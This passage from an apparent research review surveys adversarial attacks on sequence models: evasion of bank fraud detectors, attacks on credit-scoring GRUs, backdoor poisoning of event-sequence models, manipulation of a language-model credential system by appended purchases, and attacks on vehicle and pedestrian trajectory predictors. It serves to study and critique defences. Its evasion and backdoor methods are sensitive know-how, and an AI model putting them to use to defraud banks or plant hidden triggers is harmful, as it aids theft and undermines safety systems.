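The fall in ROC AUC to 0.25 overstates what dishonest borrowers could achieve. An attacker can lower the ROC AUC by making defaulters look safer or customers who repay look riskier. The competition's score counts both, but the 96% of customers who repay have no reason to make themselves look risky. The published figures do not show how far the ROC AUC would fall if only defaulters altered their histories. The rules also let participants replace old transactions, whereas a real customer would have to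 plan those transactions in advance.

In the tournament phase, participants no longer had access to the models. The ten best participants from each track entered two solutions each, and the organisers ran every attack against every defended model. ROC AUC fell by about 0.05 on average, and the fall was close to zero for some pairs of attack and model.

Zaytsev and colleagues conclude that the most effective defence is to conceal the model. The gap between the two phases only partly supports this, because the owners of the tournament models had also hardened them, and many had replaced the original GRU with a different type of model. Concealment helps less when the attacker guesses the model's type correctly. In follow-up tests, attacks computed on a similar surrogate model cut the ROC AUC by up to 0.4 with ten changes, while attacks computed on a different type of model did little more damage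 than random changes.

### Subsampling, boosting and filtering

After the competition, Zaytsev and colleagues compared the leading defences in more detail. The simplest defence draws nine random samples, each containing 90% of a customer's transactions, runs the GRU on each sample and averages the scores.

Other teams replaced the GRU with gradient boosting, a method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. A boosting model takes about 400 summary figures, such as the total spent under each merchant code, rather than reading the transactions one by one. Later studies attack detectors of this kind directly. The strongest defence combined several boosting models with a separate classifier that filters out transactions likely to come from an attack.

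The table gives the ROC AUC on the default dataset. Greedy search tries many possible replacements at each step and keeps the one that most damages the attacked model. The gradient attacks are versions of Fursov and colleagues' method.

| Model | No attack | Greedy search on the plain GRU | Greedy search on single boosting | Gradient attack on the plain GRU | Gradient attack on the subsampled GRU |
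|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRU | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| Subsampled GRU | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Single boosting model | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Five boosting models | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Boosting with filter | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

The single boosting model is robust only to attacks computed on another model, although Zaytsev and colleagues describe boosting as more robust than neural networks. When the attack is computed on the boosting model itself, the model's ROC AUC falls to 0.38, about as low as the plain GRU's under the equivalent attack. Combining five models helps, partly because three of them leave out every feature that an attacker can change. However, a model that uses only features an attacker can't change is less accurate, with a ROC AUC of 0.69 without any attack.

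The subsampled GRU looks strong in the table, since no attack moves it by more than 0.02. This is probably because averaging makes it respond differently from the plain GRU, so changes computed on the plain GRU transfer badly. The defence cannot work by deleting the attack, because each sample keeps 90% of the history. If an attacker changes ten transactions, about nine of the changes remain in an average sample. Certificates based on random deletion usually depend on dropping far more of the history.

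Results on a second dataset support this doubt. On churn data, where histories average about 100 transactions, five changes computed on the plain GRU cut the subsampled model's performance from 0.76 to 0.59. The published comparison includes a gradient attack computed on the subsampled model but no greedy search aimed at it. On the plain GRU, the gradient attack did more damage than greedy search. Greedy search might do more damage to the subsampled model, because random sampling makes gradients noisy and a search can compare averaged scores instead. Until someone runs that search, the 0.70 in the table's last column is weak evidence of the model's worst-case performance.

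Filtering performed best on both datasets. On churn it kept the ROC AUC at 0.78 or above in every reported test, and it hardly reduced performance on clean data. However, the filter was trained on a range of known attacks, and none of the attacks in the comparison was designed to evade it. An attacker who knew of the filter could restrict the search to transactions that it accepts. This would leave fewer options, but the experiments do not show how many.

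In the competition, shuffling a customer's transactions and averaging the results also, unexpectedly, did not hurt accuracy. The organisers conclude that the order of transactions can safely be ignored. On this task, the model seems to depend mainly on what people buy and how much they spend. A payment that an attacker appends today can therefore have about the same effect as one inserted months ago. Fursov and colleagues had suspected instead that recurrent models respond most to the latest transactions, so the importance of order probably varies between tasks.

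### Backdoors in training

An attacker who can interfere with training can also plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model give a chosen answer whenever a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. In *Hiding Backdoors within Event Sequence Data via Poisoning Attacks*, Ermilova, Kovtun and colleagues (2023) planted backdoors in models that predict churn, age group and marital status from merchant codes. The triggers were one or two rare codes at the end of a transaction history.

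The best-hidden version of the attack changed only what a trained model had learned about two rare codes. The model's accuracy on clean histories did not change. On the marital status dataset, histories with the trigger got the attacker's chosen answer 82% to 86% of the time. On the other two datasets, they did so 41% to 76% of the time, and since there were only two possible answers, some of these backdoors did not work at all.

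A second design gave a transformer separate output layers for clean and triggered histories, and a detector to choose between them. The layer for triggered histories gave the attacker's answer 95% to 100% of the time, while the same models were right on only about 64% of clean histories. But someone has to build these extra parts into the model, and anyone who inspected the architecture could see them. These results mainly apply to attacks by insiders and outside suppliers of models. *Backdoor Attack against One-Class Sequential Anomaly Detection Models* (2024) describes a related backdoor in LSTMs that monitor system logs.

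### Transformers trained on payments

More advanced models than the recurrent networks in these studies are now in use. Yeh and colleagues found that a transformer outperformed a GRU on Visa's transactions, and *TransactionGPT* (2025) describes another transformer trained on billions of payments. *From Tabular to Transformers* (Shah and Yang, 2026) reports that the American financial company Chime replaced hand-made features with learned event sequences in four production models. Han and colleagues state that Ant International has used their transformer since June 2026 and that it cut the loss rate by 37.88% compared with the company's existing fraud system.

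There appears to be no published attack on any of these deployed models. Some of their inputs would be harder to manipulate than a list of merchant codes. Yeh and colleagues' model uses signals from the payment network, such as the codes that banks return when they decline a payment, and Han and colleagues' model uses links between customers. A customer who adds a few purchases controls only part of such a model's input. Nobody seems to have measured how much protection this gives.

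*Differentiable Adversarial Attacks for Marked Temporal Point Processes* (Chakraborty, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest experiment on a transformer for event sequences. The target model predicts the type and time of the next event in a history. The attack reorders past events and shifts their times, while a penalty keeps the altered history close to the original. The table shows how often the model still predicted the right event type.

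| Data | No attack | Black-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taobao (online shopping) | 43.7% | 16.0% | 9.2% |
| Twitter | 60.5% | 56.6% | 55.8% |
| Electricity use | 93.0% | 91.9% | 88.0% |
| Health | 63.7% | 61.7% | 42.6% |

The attack did the most damage on the Taobao shopping data, which resemble card payments most. Adversarial training helped. Models trained on other attacks had a black-box accuracy of about 41% on Taobao, though their white-box accuracy was still only 19% to 21%. The black-box test favours the attacker, because the surrogate was mainly the same kind of model trained on the same data from a different random start. Even so, the attack barely transferred on the health data. The Taobao figures show what a transformer can be sensitive to, but not what a customer could do, because a cardholder could choose when to make future payments but could not reorder past ones.

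*πCreds* (Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues, 2026) tests an attacker whose limits are much closer to a customer's. It studies a system in which a language model reads a person's verified purchase history and issues a credential, such as a score for creditworthiness or product knowledge. In the security test, an open model with 7 billion parameters rated buyers' knowledge of electronics on a ten-point scale from their Amazon purchases. The attacker could only append real purchases, within a fixed budget, and the system ignored purchases under $10.

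Error here is the distance from the model's rating to the nearest of three ratings from larger models. It averaged 0.45 points without an attack, 1.24 when the attacker could spend $20 and 1.75 when the attacker could spend $100. The purchases in a history totaled $550 on average. Requiring the attacker to make real purchases limited the damage, because an attacker who could insert any text could move the rating arbitrarily far.

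Breckenridge and colleagues treat these figures as a lower bound, because a better search might do more damage for the same money. But the attack counted changes in either direction, and a person who wants a high rating gains nothing from a lower one. A bank's own risk model, trained on repayment or fraud records, might also behave quite differently from a general language model. The countermeasures they suggest include ignoring recent purchases, which would force an attacker to plan ahead. This would suit fraud detection poorly, since the latest payments often reveal a stolen card.

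Work on other financial models adds little evidence about models that read transactions. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) tests a transformer on loan records with a fixed set of fields instead of a sequence. Four attacks lowered its ROC AUC from 0.901 to between 0.855 and 0.878. After adversarial training with FGSM, the model scored 0.897 on clean data but 0.952 on data attacked with FGSM. An attack should not raise the score, and it probably did here because FGSM uses the true label to compute its changes and the model learned to detect traces of the label in the changed inputs. The higher score is therefore little evidence of robustness to an attacker who uses a different method.

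*FraudBench* (2026), a set of robustness tests for fraud models, describes the research as fragmented across datasets, models, attacks and measures. It does not include a sequence model, but its distinction between discarding impossible attacks after a search and searching only among possible ones still applies to sequence models. An attack method that often produces impossible transaction histories may look weak once those are discarded, even though feasible attacks exist that its search missed.

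Surrogates for payment models may become easier to build. *EventGPT* (2026) presents what its developers believe is the first generative model of banking events with openly available weights. Without labelled examples, it predicts whether a customer will have each of five types of event for the first time, with a ROC AUC of 0.79 to 0.92. The weights fit the data format of one public benchmark, so another institution would have to run the code on its own records. An outsider imitating a particular bank's model would still need data like that bank's, which is why it was generous to assume, in the 2021 experiments, that the attacker had 35% of the customer records.

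## Evasion of fraud detectors that summarise a customer's history

Many fraud detectors score a fixed list of summary figures rather than reading a customer's payments one by one. The bank computes these figures from each new payment and the customer's history, so an attacker can change the model's input only by making payments that alter the figures.

### From payments to summary figures

The raw record of an online bank transfer contains the amount, the time, the recipient's account number and the internet address of the connection. Carminati, Santini and colleagues, in *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (2020), describe how a bank combines this record with the customer's earlier ones. The features include the number of payments in the past hour, day and month, the total and mean amount of those payments, and whether the customer has paid this recipient before. One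 feature set in the study describes each payment with 27 numbers. The attacker can freely choose only the amount and the time, because the money has to go to an account the attacker can draw on.

Suppose a customer has paid €100 and €300 in the past week, and an attacker with access to the account sends €2,500 to a new recipient. The weekly count becomes 3, the sum €2,900 and the mean about €967. An attack designed for images treats every input number as separately adjustable. It might lower the fraud score by changing the weekly mean to €500 and leaving all the other features the same. But three payments with a mean of €500 add up to €1,500, which is less than the new payment alone, so no payment can produce those figures. The attacker could lower the mean to €500 by sending €1,100 instead, but this would also change the amount and the sum, and the score might not drop.

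Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, write that payments matching a chosen set of features are "extremely hard or even impossible to find". Some features also depend on facts the attacker cannot see, they note, such as the number of recent frauds at a shop's payment terminal. Because some sets of features are so hard to match, a norm ball around the features contains many points that no payment could produce, and a certificate for that ball covers those points too.

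Carminati and colleagues also tested image-style attacks without this obstacle, by assuming an insider who can write features directly into the bank's system. Their gradient attack evaded the neural network it was computed on 99.3% of the time. Only 16.1% of the altered frauds also evaded a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, even though both models had the same training data and features. Poor transfer between different types of model was therefore a second reason that image-style attacks failed here.

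An attack can also fail because of a mistake in the test. Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, ran three standard attacks on a model of loan applications, treating rejected applications as frauds. None succeeded at first, because the attack software stopped once the score fell below 0.5, while the model flagged any score above 0.192. With the right threshold, all three succeeded every time. Up to 87% of the values they produced were unrealistic, such as a yes-or-no field set to something in between, but ruling these out did not lower the success rate. An applicant can change many fields on a loan form directly, so these results are weak evidence about features computed from past payments.

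### Six detectors and four levels of knowledge

In the main attack in the 2020 study, the attacker chooses payments rather than changing the features directly, which avoids feature values that no real payments could produce. The attacker trains a surrogate detector, uses it to score possible payments, and makes only those the surrogate accepts. The study assumes that the attacker can see a month of the customer's past payments and make transfers from the account, for instance through malware on the customer's device.

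The researchers had two datasets from the same bank, one with about 549,000 transactions from 2012–13 and one with about 471,000 from 2014–15. Neither contained known frauds, so the team added synthetic ones designed with the bank's experts. They trained the bank's detectors on four months of the later dataset and tested them on the fifth. In each test, they counted the highest-scoring 1% of transactions as flagged, because the bank's staff can inspect about that many.

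There were six detectors:

- a random forest
- a neural network with two hidden layers
- XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting
- logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability
- an active-learning system, which combines anomaly detection with a random forest trained on analysts' feedback
- Banksealer, a system in use at the bank, which compares each payment with profiles of customer behaviour

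None of them was a recurrent network.

The attacker planned 1,600 fraudulent payments in each of three scenarios: 20 payments of €2,500 per customer, 10 of €10,000, or 5 of €15,000. The table gives the range across the scenarios. The evasion rate is the share of the attacker's payments that the detector did not flag, averaged over customers. The second column shows how many ordinary synthetic frauds each detector missed in an earlier validation test.

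| Detector | Ordinary frauds missed | Evasion rate, black-box | Planned payments made, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 4% | 60–63% | 31–39% |
| Neural network | 13% | 85–89% | 68–78% |
| XGBoost | 6% | 80–87% | 57–73% |
| Active learning | 10% | 54–84% | 28–32% |
| Logistic regression | 54% | 98–100% | 97–100% |
| Banksealer | 89% | 75–95% | 22–97% |

The attack clearly helped frauds evade the random forest, the neural network and XGBoost, which had missed few ordinary frauds. The comparison is rough, because the ordinary frauds followed other patterns. Banksealer's high evasion rate is almost no evidence of the attack's effect, since the system had already missed 89% of the ordinary frauds. Carminati and colleagues could not tune Banksealer as they had the other detectors, and kept the settings of the bank's analysts. The analysts mainly distrusted payments from abroad, but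 the attacker in this test connected from within the country.

Banksealer had done better in an earlier study by some of the same researchers. In *Security Evaluation of a Banking Fraud Analysis System*, Carminati, Polino and colleagues (2018) found that it caught 65% to 81% of a mix of ordinary synthetic frauds when staff reviewed the top 1% of transactions. They then tried a mimicry attack, in which the attacker imitates the customer's usual spending. When the attacker injected only a few such frauds, reviewing the top 1% caught 19% to 20% of them among customers with enough history to build a good profile, and staff had to review the top 5% to catch them all. When customers with little history were included, reviewing the top 1% caught 5% to 8%, and staff had to review the top 11% to catch them all. The bank's analysts could check between 1% and 5% of transactions.

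The detection rate of "up to 80%" against mimicry in the 2018 study's introduction comes from a less realistic test. The attacker injected about 10,000 frauds, and the analysts were assumed to review as many transactions as there were frauds. That is more than three times the roughly 3,000 transactions in 5% of the ranking.

### What the attacker's knowledge added

The four levels of knowledge in the 2020 study differed in what the attacker knew about the bank's detector:

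- **Black-box:** the attacker had only the older dataset and did not know the features or the type of model.
- **Black-box with data:** the attacker had the bank's actual training data.
- **Grey-box:** the attacker had the older data but knew how the bank computed its features.
- **White-box:** the attacker had an exact copy of the detector.

Access to anything less than a full copy of the detector made little difference to the evasion rate. Against the random forest, the rate was 60% to 63% in the black-box test, 57% to 59% with the training data and 52% to 65% with the features. These differences are hard to interpret because the surrogate also let through a different number of payments each time. The surrogate was a random forest in all these tests, which should have helped the attacker most against the bank's random forest, yet that detector was harder to evade than the neural network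 and XGBoost.

In the white-box test, the evasion rate was 100% for every detector in every scenario, because the surrogate was the bank's own detector and the attacker made only the payments that it accepted. The share of planned payments that the attacker could make is more informative. The attacker could make nearly all of them against logistic regression and about a third against the random forest.

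In one of Carminati and colleagues' scenarios, the white-box attacker stole less than the black-box attacker, so the white-box losses are not the upper limit on the bank's losses that the paper takes them to be. In that scenario, with payments of €15,000, the white-box attacker stole €7.7 million from customers protected by the random forest, while the black-box attacker stole €8.1 million. The white-box attacker held back every payment that would have raised an alarm. The black-box attacker made more payments, and more money got through even though the bank flagged many of them. A white-box test gives the worst case only if the attacker makes the best possible use of what they know.

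### One payment and one customer

In the first scenario, the evasion rate against the random forest was 63%, yet the detector noticed 93% of the attacks on individual customers. An attack counts as noticed if the detector flags at least one of the payments. The surrogate had let through 58.5% of the 20 planned payments, or about 12 per customer. If each of the 12 had a 63% chance of passing, independently of the others, the chance that all of them passed would be:

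0.63¹² ≈ 0.004

The bank would then notice more than 99% of the attacks, because a dozen fraudulent payments in a row would almost never all pass, even though a single one was more likely to pass than not.

The measured figure is lower than 99% partly because the number of payments varied between customers, and an attack with only two or three is more likely to go unnoticed. Payments from one customer's account also probably tend to pass or fail together. The neural network's evasion rate was 85%, so by the same calculation the bank should have noticed 86% of attacks, but it noticed only 44%. The flagged payments must have been concentrated among fewer customers than expected by chance. This could happen if a transfer of €2,500 is normal for some customers and very unusual for others.

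Attacks with fewer payments gave the bank fewer chances to detect them. The three scenarios had about 12, 5 and 3.5 payments per customer. The random forest detected 93%, 84% and 68% of attacks respectively, even though the size of each payment grew from €2,500 to €15,000. The active-learning detector's rate fell from 100% to 36%. Carminati and colleagues conclude that the method is very risky for a criminal, because the third scenario gives only about a 32% chance of robbing one customer undetected by the random forest. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of robbing three customers undetected is about 3%.

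The evasion rate also seems to overstate what the attacker would gain. In the first scenario, the reported loss with the random forest was about €650,000, or 260 payments of €2,500. The attacker had made about 936 payments, so the loss corresponds to 28% of them, compared with an evasion rate of 63%. The study does not explain the gap, but it would arise if the researchers counted only the money that left each account before the first alarm, because a bank would probably block further payments after that.

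The number of customers whose attack goes unnoticed matters to a bank at least as much as the number of payments that pass, because once staff confirm that one payment is fraudulent, they can check the customer's other recent payments. The per-customer figures assume that staff recognise every flagged fraud, which the experiments did not test. The study also did not compare how many honest payments each detector flagged while under attack. Carminati and colleagues note that a robust detector with many false alarms might be too expensive to use.

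### An attack that learns by trial and error

The 2018 and 2020 studies both assume that the attacker can see the customer's past payments. In *FRAUD-RLA*, Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) argue that this makes the attacks hard to carry out at scale, because infecting a customer's device is much harder than stealing or copying a card. They also point out that many detectors use the history of the shop's payment terminal, which malware on the customer's device would not reveal. Surrogate attacks also usually need labelled fraud data, which banks rarely release.

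They also criticise methods borrowed from image recognition. Those attacks keep changes small so that a person will not notice them, but a fraudster does not need to do this because bank staff look at only a few suspicious payments. Many image attacks also send the model many test inputs before the real one. With a stolen card, every test is an actual payment, and a failed one may get the card blocked. The attacker therefore has to balance learning about the detector against using what they already know.

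FRAUD-RLA handles this balance with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards it receives. The attack divides a payment's features into those the attacker can set, those the attacker can only see, and those the attacker can neither set nor see. For each payment, the program chooses values for the features the attacker can set, and receives a reward of 1 if the payment passes and 0 if it does not. It needs no training data and no access to the customer's history.

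Lunghi and colleagues tested the attack on a random forest and a non-recurrent neural network, each combined with a rule that rejected extreme values. They used three datasets. The first came from a simulator of card payments, and some of its features summarised the history of the customer and the terminal. The second held about 250,000 real card payments from September 2013, labelled as genuine or fraudulent, and the third was purely artificial. They compared the attack with simple mimicry attacks, which draw values from the distribution of genuine payments.

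The table shows the average share of payments that passed when the attacker had little control. Little control means that the attacker could set none of the history features in the simulated data and only a quarter of all features in the real data.

| Data and detector | First 300 attempts | First 4,000 attempts | Best mimicry attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, random forest | 24% | 28% | 26% |
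| Simulated, neural network | 77–80% | 97% | 33% |
| Real, random forest | 46–48% | 64–69% | 34–35% |
| Real, neural network | 88% | 96% | 26–28% |

As in the 2020 study, the neural network was much easier to evade than the random forest. The two had caught ordinary frauds about equally often, so accuracy on ordinary frauds was a poor guide to robustness. When the attacker could set every feature, mimicry usually did better than FRAUD-RLA. On one artificial dataset, mimicry evaded the random forest every time, while FRAUD-RLA did so only 53% of the time.

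The results on real payments are less realistic than they appear. To protect privacy, the dataset's publishers replaced most of the original fields with mathematical mixtures of them, and the researchers chose at random which mixtures the attacker could set. A real payment changes many of these mixtures at once, so there may be no payment with the values the attack chose. Image-style attacks have the same problem with summary features. The simulated data keep the meaning of each feature, and on those data the attack had almost no advantage over mimicry when the detector was a random forest.

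The number of attempts is another obstacle. If a rejected payment always gets the card blocked, as appears to happen in the paper's model of a fraud detector, an attacker with a 46% success rate over 300 attempts would lose about 162 cards. At the 88% success rate against the neural network, the attacker would lose about 36. The attacker also learns the outcome of each payment immediately, whereas a real bank may approve a payment and block the card later, after staff have reviewed the payment. Lunghi and colleagues leave delayed feedback to future work.

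The simulation also treats each payment as a separate event, so a fraud does not add to the counts and sums for the next one. A real attacker who used the same card several times would change the card's history with every payment. Lunghi and colleagues state that FRAUD-RLA is not ready for use against a real system, and present it as a tool for testing detectors.

### Evidence from real systems and real fraud

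Only one of these studies reports a test on a live system. In a separate experiment, Cartella and colleagues altered 44 fraudulent transactions using a surrogate model and submitted them to a production system. The risk score fell for 35 of them, and the system accepted 6 of the 44 (13.6%) without human review. With so few cases, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 27%. The researchers gave no details of the system or the transactions for confidentiality reasons, so readers can't tell whether the system used a customer's history.

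None of the studies described so far attacks a recurrent detector trained on real fraud labels. Fursov and colleagues attacked recurrent networks without fraud labels, while FRAUD-RLA used real fraud labels but attacked two non-recurrent detectors. Such a test may exist elsewhere, and banks and payment companies may have run unpublished ones.

It is hard to say how far the results for summary features apply to recurrent detectors. A recurrent detector takes the payments themselves as input, so an attacker does not need to find a payment that matches a set of altered features. But it may also detect an unusual order or rhythm of payments that counts and sums conceal. The probability argument still applies, because any detector that scores each payment has a new chance to raise an alarm every time the attacker uses the account.

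None of the five studies of fraud detectors documents a criminal using such methods. In 2018, Carminati and colleagues wrote that they knew of no banking malware with evasion techniques of this kind, though they expected criminals to develop them once banks adopted better detectors. That statement is eight years old, so it is not evidence of current practice. Lunghi and colleagues cite earlier research in which most fraudsters did not seem to consider the cardholder's past behaviour before their first fraud with a stolen card.

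Criminal use would also be hard to recognise. When a customer reports a fraud that the bank missed, the record shows the amount, time and recipient, but not whether the criminal arrived at them with a surrogate model, by trial and error or by luck.

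## Attacks on models that predict where pedestrians and vehicles will move

A fraudster can influence a bank's model only through payments. A driver who wants to mislead an automated car has more direct control, because the car's prediction model takes the positions of nearby vehicles as input and the driver chooses one vehicle's positions. Physics limits this control, since a real vehicle cannot jump a metre sideways. Swerving wildly also changes the future path that the model is meant to predict. Much of the disagreement between studies is about how to express these limits.

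### The attack as an optimisation problem

The software in automated cars works in stages. The perception stage finds and tracks nearby objects, often with LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. The prediction stage forecasts where each object will go, and the planning stage then chooses the car's path.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, study an attacker who drives near an automated car along a slightly altered path. Let H be the vehicle's recorded past positions, F its recorded future and δ the change to the past. The attacker looks for the δ that solves:

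maximise error( f(H + δ), F ), with δ and the motion H + δ inside set limits

The attack may not move any position by more than 1 metre. Lanes in the datasets are about 3.7 metres wide and cars about 1.7 metres, so a car in the middle of its lane has 1 metre to spare on each side. Speed, acceleration and the rate at which acceleration changes must also stay within three standard deviations of their averages in the dataset. If a change breaks a limit, the method scales the whole change down until it meets all the limits.

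Limiting only how far an attacker can shift each recorded position would allow impossible motion. Suppose a vehicle moves at a steady speed and the attacker shifts one position forward by d metres. The acceleration at that point then changes by 2d/Δt², where Δt is the time between positions. With positions every 0.5 seconds, a shift of 0.5 metres changes the acceleration by 4 m/s², which is firm braking. With positions every 0.1 seconds, the same shift changes it by 100 m/s², about ten times the acceleration of gravity. No car can move that way, so a strange prediction for this motion would reveal little about the model's safety on the road.

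The usual error measures, ADE and FDE, ignore direction. A prediction that is 2 metres too far forward has the same error as one that is 2 metres too far left, but only the second is likely to put the vehicle in the next lane. Zhang and colleagues therefore also measure the average deviation to the left, right, front and rear:

D = (1/L) Σ (pₜ − sₜ) · rₜ

Here pₜ is the predicted position, sₜ is the true position, rₜ is an arrow of length 1 in the chosen direction and L is the number of predicted steps. If a prediction is 2 metres ahead of the true position and 1 metre to its left, the distance is 2.24 metres, the deviation to the front is 2 metres and the deviation to the left is 1 metre. An attacker maximises the deviation to the left to fake a lane change to the left, and the deviation to the rear to fake braking.

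### Three models and three datasets

Zhang and colleagues attacked three models: FQA, which uses an LSTM; GRIP++, which uses a GRU; and Trajectron++, which uses both and can also take a map as input. They picked 100 scenes each from the Apolloscape and nuScenes datasets, which cover city traffic, and the NGSIM dataset, which covers highway traffic. The table gives the ADE in metres before and after a white-box attack on a single prediction.

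| Model | Apolloscape | NGSIM | nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FQA | 2.37 → 5.64 | 5.44 → 7.05 | 5.28 → 7.83 |
| GRIP++ | 1.97 → 7.14 | 7.29 → 9.24 | 5.46 → 8.32 |
| Trajectron++ | 1.31 → 7.11 | 2.31 → 9.64 | 5.31 → 8.73 |
| Trajectron++ with map | – | – | 2.69 → 6.81 |

The paper reports that the attack increased prediction error by about 150% on average (167% for ADE and 150% for FDE). The increases ranged from 27% for GRIP++ on NGSIM to 443% for Trajectron++ on Apolloscape. They were largest, in percentage terms, for the models with the smallest errors before the attack. Trajectron++ was the most accurate model on Apolloscape and NGSIM, but under attack FQA had the lowest error on both. FQA relies mainly on the last two positions, so changes to earlier ones have little effect.

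Zhang and colleagues conclude that a map makes a model more robust, but the table supports this only in part. Under attack, Trajectron++ had a lower error with a map than without one, but the attack increased its error more with the map (4.1 metres) than without it (3.4 metres).

In 62.2% of attacks, the average deviation was more than 1.85 metres, or half a lane, which the researchers treat as likely to affect the automated car's decisions. This threshold makes sense for sideways deviations, but it is low for forward and backward ones, because a car travelling at 10 m/s covers 1.85 metres in less than 0.2 seconds.

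The white-box attack used PGD. The black-box attack used particle swarm optimisation, which repeatedly moves a set of candidate changes towards the best one found so far. This method needs the model's predictions but not its gradients, and on Apolloscape it did about as much damage as the white-box attack. The search is easy because an Apolloscape history has only six positions, or 12 numbers, and the limits rule out most changes. But with ten candidates and up to 100 rounds, the attacker may need about 1,000 predictions per scene. An attacker can't collect that many from a passing car, so even a black-box attack requires a copy of the model or some other way to query it.

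Changes computed on one model also raised the error of the others in about 90% of cases. Zhang and colleagues score transfer as the error on the target model divided by the error on the model attacked directly. The scores were 61% to 65% when the target was FQA but only about 16% when it was Trajectron++. The score uses total error rather than the increase in error, so part of this gap may be because Trajectron++ is more accurate.

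Sustaining an attack is harder than misleading a single prediction, because a car makes a new prediction several times a second and one altered path has to distort all of them. On Apolloscape, attacking a single prediction raised ADE by 239%, and 54% of deviations exceeded 1.85 metres. When the attack covered three seconds of predictions, those figures fell to 142% and 22%. Smaller shifts also had less effect, though not in proportion. ADE still rose by 86% when shifts were limited to 0.2 metres instead of 1 metre.

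The attacker has to plan the path before knowing how other road users will move. In a test on 75 scenes, the attacker used predicted positions for everyone else, and the error was still about 95% of what it was with perfect knowledge of their movements.

### Augmentation and smoothing as defences

Attacked paths often alternate quickly between speeding up and slowing down, which is rare in ordinary driving. Zhang and colleagues based their defences on this pattern. One defence, data augmentation, adds random, physically possible changes to half of the training paths. Another, smoothing, replaces each position with the average of itself and its two neighbours.

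Using both in training reduced the error under attack by 28% according to the paper's introduction and 26% according to its results section, but raised the error on ordinary paths by 11%. The attacker in this test knew about the defence and adapted to it.

The remaining error is large. On Apolloscape, the attack raises the average error from 1 metre to about 3.4 metres. A 26% reduction lowers this to about 2.5 metres, compared with 1.1 metres for the defended model on ordinary paths.

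Smoothing is easier to add to a model already in use, but it works less well there. It cut the error under attack by 13% and raised the error without an attack by 28%. Smoothing only the paths a detector marked as suspicious limited the increase to 6% and reduced the error under attack by about as much. The detector caught 88% of attacked paths, but it also flagged 27% of normal ones.

### Altering the controls instead of the positions

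In *AdvDO* (2022), Cao, Xiao and colleagues argue that limits taken from dataset statistics are too coarse to keep paths realistic. They point out that the highest acceleration in nuScenes is over 20 m/s², about twice what a top sports car can reach. This example is a little unfair to Zhang and colleagues, who limited forward acceleration on nuScenes to 2.55 m/s². Stronger evidence comes from a direct check, in which 9% to 14% of the earlier method's paths, depending on the model under attack, bent more sharply than a car can turn.

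Cao and colleagues avoid the problem by altering the vehicle's controls and computing the positions from them. Their vehicle model has two controls, the acceleration a and the curvature κ, which measures how sharply the path bends. At each step, the model updates the speed v and the heading θ:

vₜ₊₁ = vₜ + aₜ Δt

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + vₜ κₜ Δt

The speed and heading then give the next position. The recorded positions are half a second apart, which is too sparse for good estimates of the controls, so the method first reconstructs a detailed, drivable path through them. It then uses PGD to alter the controls within the limits of a real vehicle. Every equation in the vehicle model is differentiable, so the gradient of the prediction error can pass back through the prediction model and the vehicle model to each control. Other loss terms keep the path close to the original and away from other vehicles.

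The researchers attacked Trajectron++ and a transformer called AgentFormer on 150 nuScenes scenes. The table gives the average displacement error (ADE) in metres. The third column shows results for the earlier search after they replaced its statistical limits with the limits of a real vehicle.

| Model | No attack | Earlier search | Earlier search, real vehicle limits | AdvDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
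| AgentFormer with map | 1.83 | 2.34 | 1.88 | 3.39 |
| AgentFormer without map | 2.20 | 2.66 | 2.20 | 3.81 |
| Trajectron++ with map | 1.88 | 2.53 | 1.93 | 3.20 |
| Trajectron++ without map | 2.10 | 2.76 | 2.17 | 3.58 |

With realistic limits, the earlier search had almost no effect, but AdvDO raised the error by 70% to 85% within the same limits. The earlier result therefore did not show that these models were robust to drivable paths. The earlier search probably failed because it shrinks the whole change whenever one step breaks a limit.

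The abstract of *AdvDO* reports that prediction error rose by more than 50% on general measures and 37% on planning-aware ones. Planning-aware measures give more weight to errors that would affect the car's own plan, so an error about a vehicle turning across its path counts for more than one about a vehicle driving away. Individual results differ from the abstract's figures. The final error of AgentFormer without a map rose by only 25%, while the planning-aware ADE rose by 40% to 53% across the four models.

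Much of the added prediction error came from changes to the most recent part of the path. When the researchers kept the vehicle's current state fixed and altered only its earlier path, average displacement error (ADE) rose by 15% to 32%. Adversarial training increased robustness by 54%. Training on paths from the earlier search worked much less well, which suggests that defences need to be trained on realistic attacks.

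These results assume a white-box attacker who also knows the future paths of everyone nearby.

### Pedestrians and predicted collisions

Many pedestrian models are "socially aware", meaning they are designed to learn how people react to one another. People nearly always avoid walking into each other, so a model that has learned this should rarely predict collisions. In *Are socially-aware trajectory prediction models really socially-aware?*, Saadatnejad, Bahari and colleagues (2021) tested whether small changes to one person's past path could make six such models predict collisions.

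The attack could shift each of the person's past positions by up to 0.2 metres, but it left everyone else's unchanged. A collision meant that two people's predicted positions came within 0.2 metres of each other at the same moment. The table shows how often collisions happened.

| Model | Collisions before the attack | Collisions after the attack | Average shift per position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social-LSTM | 7.8% | 89.8% | 3.1 cm |
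| Social-Attention | 9.4% | 86.4% | 5.7 cm |
| Social-GAN | 13.9% | 85.0% | 3.4 cm |
| Directional-Pooling | 7.3% | 88.0% | 4.2 cm |
| Social-STGCNN | 16.3% | 59.1% | 11 cm |
| PECNet | 15.0% | 64.9% | 7.1 cm |

The last two models used different data from the first four, so their lower rates do not show that they are more robust.

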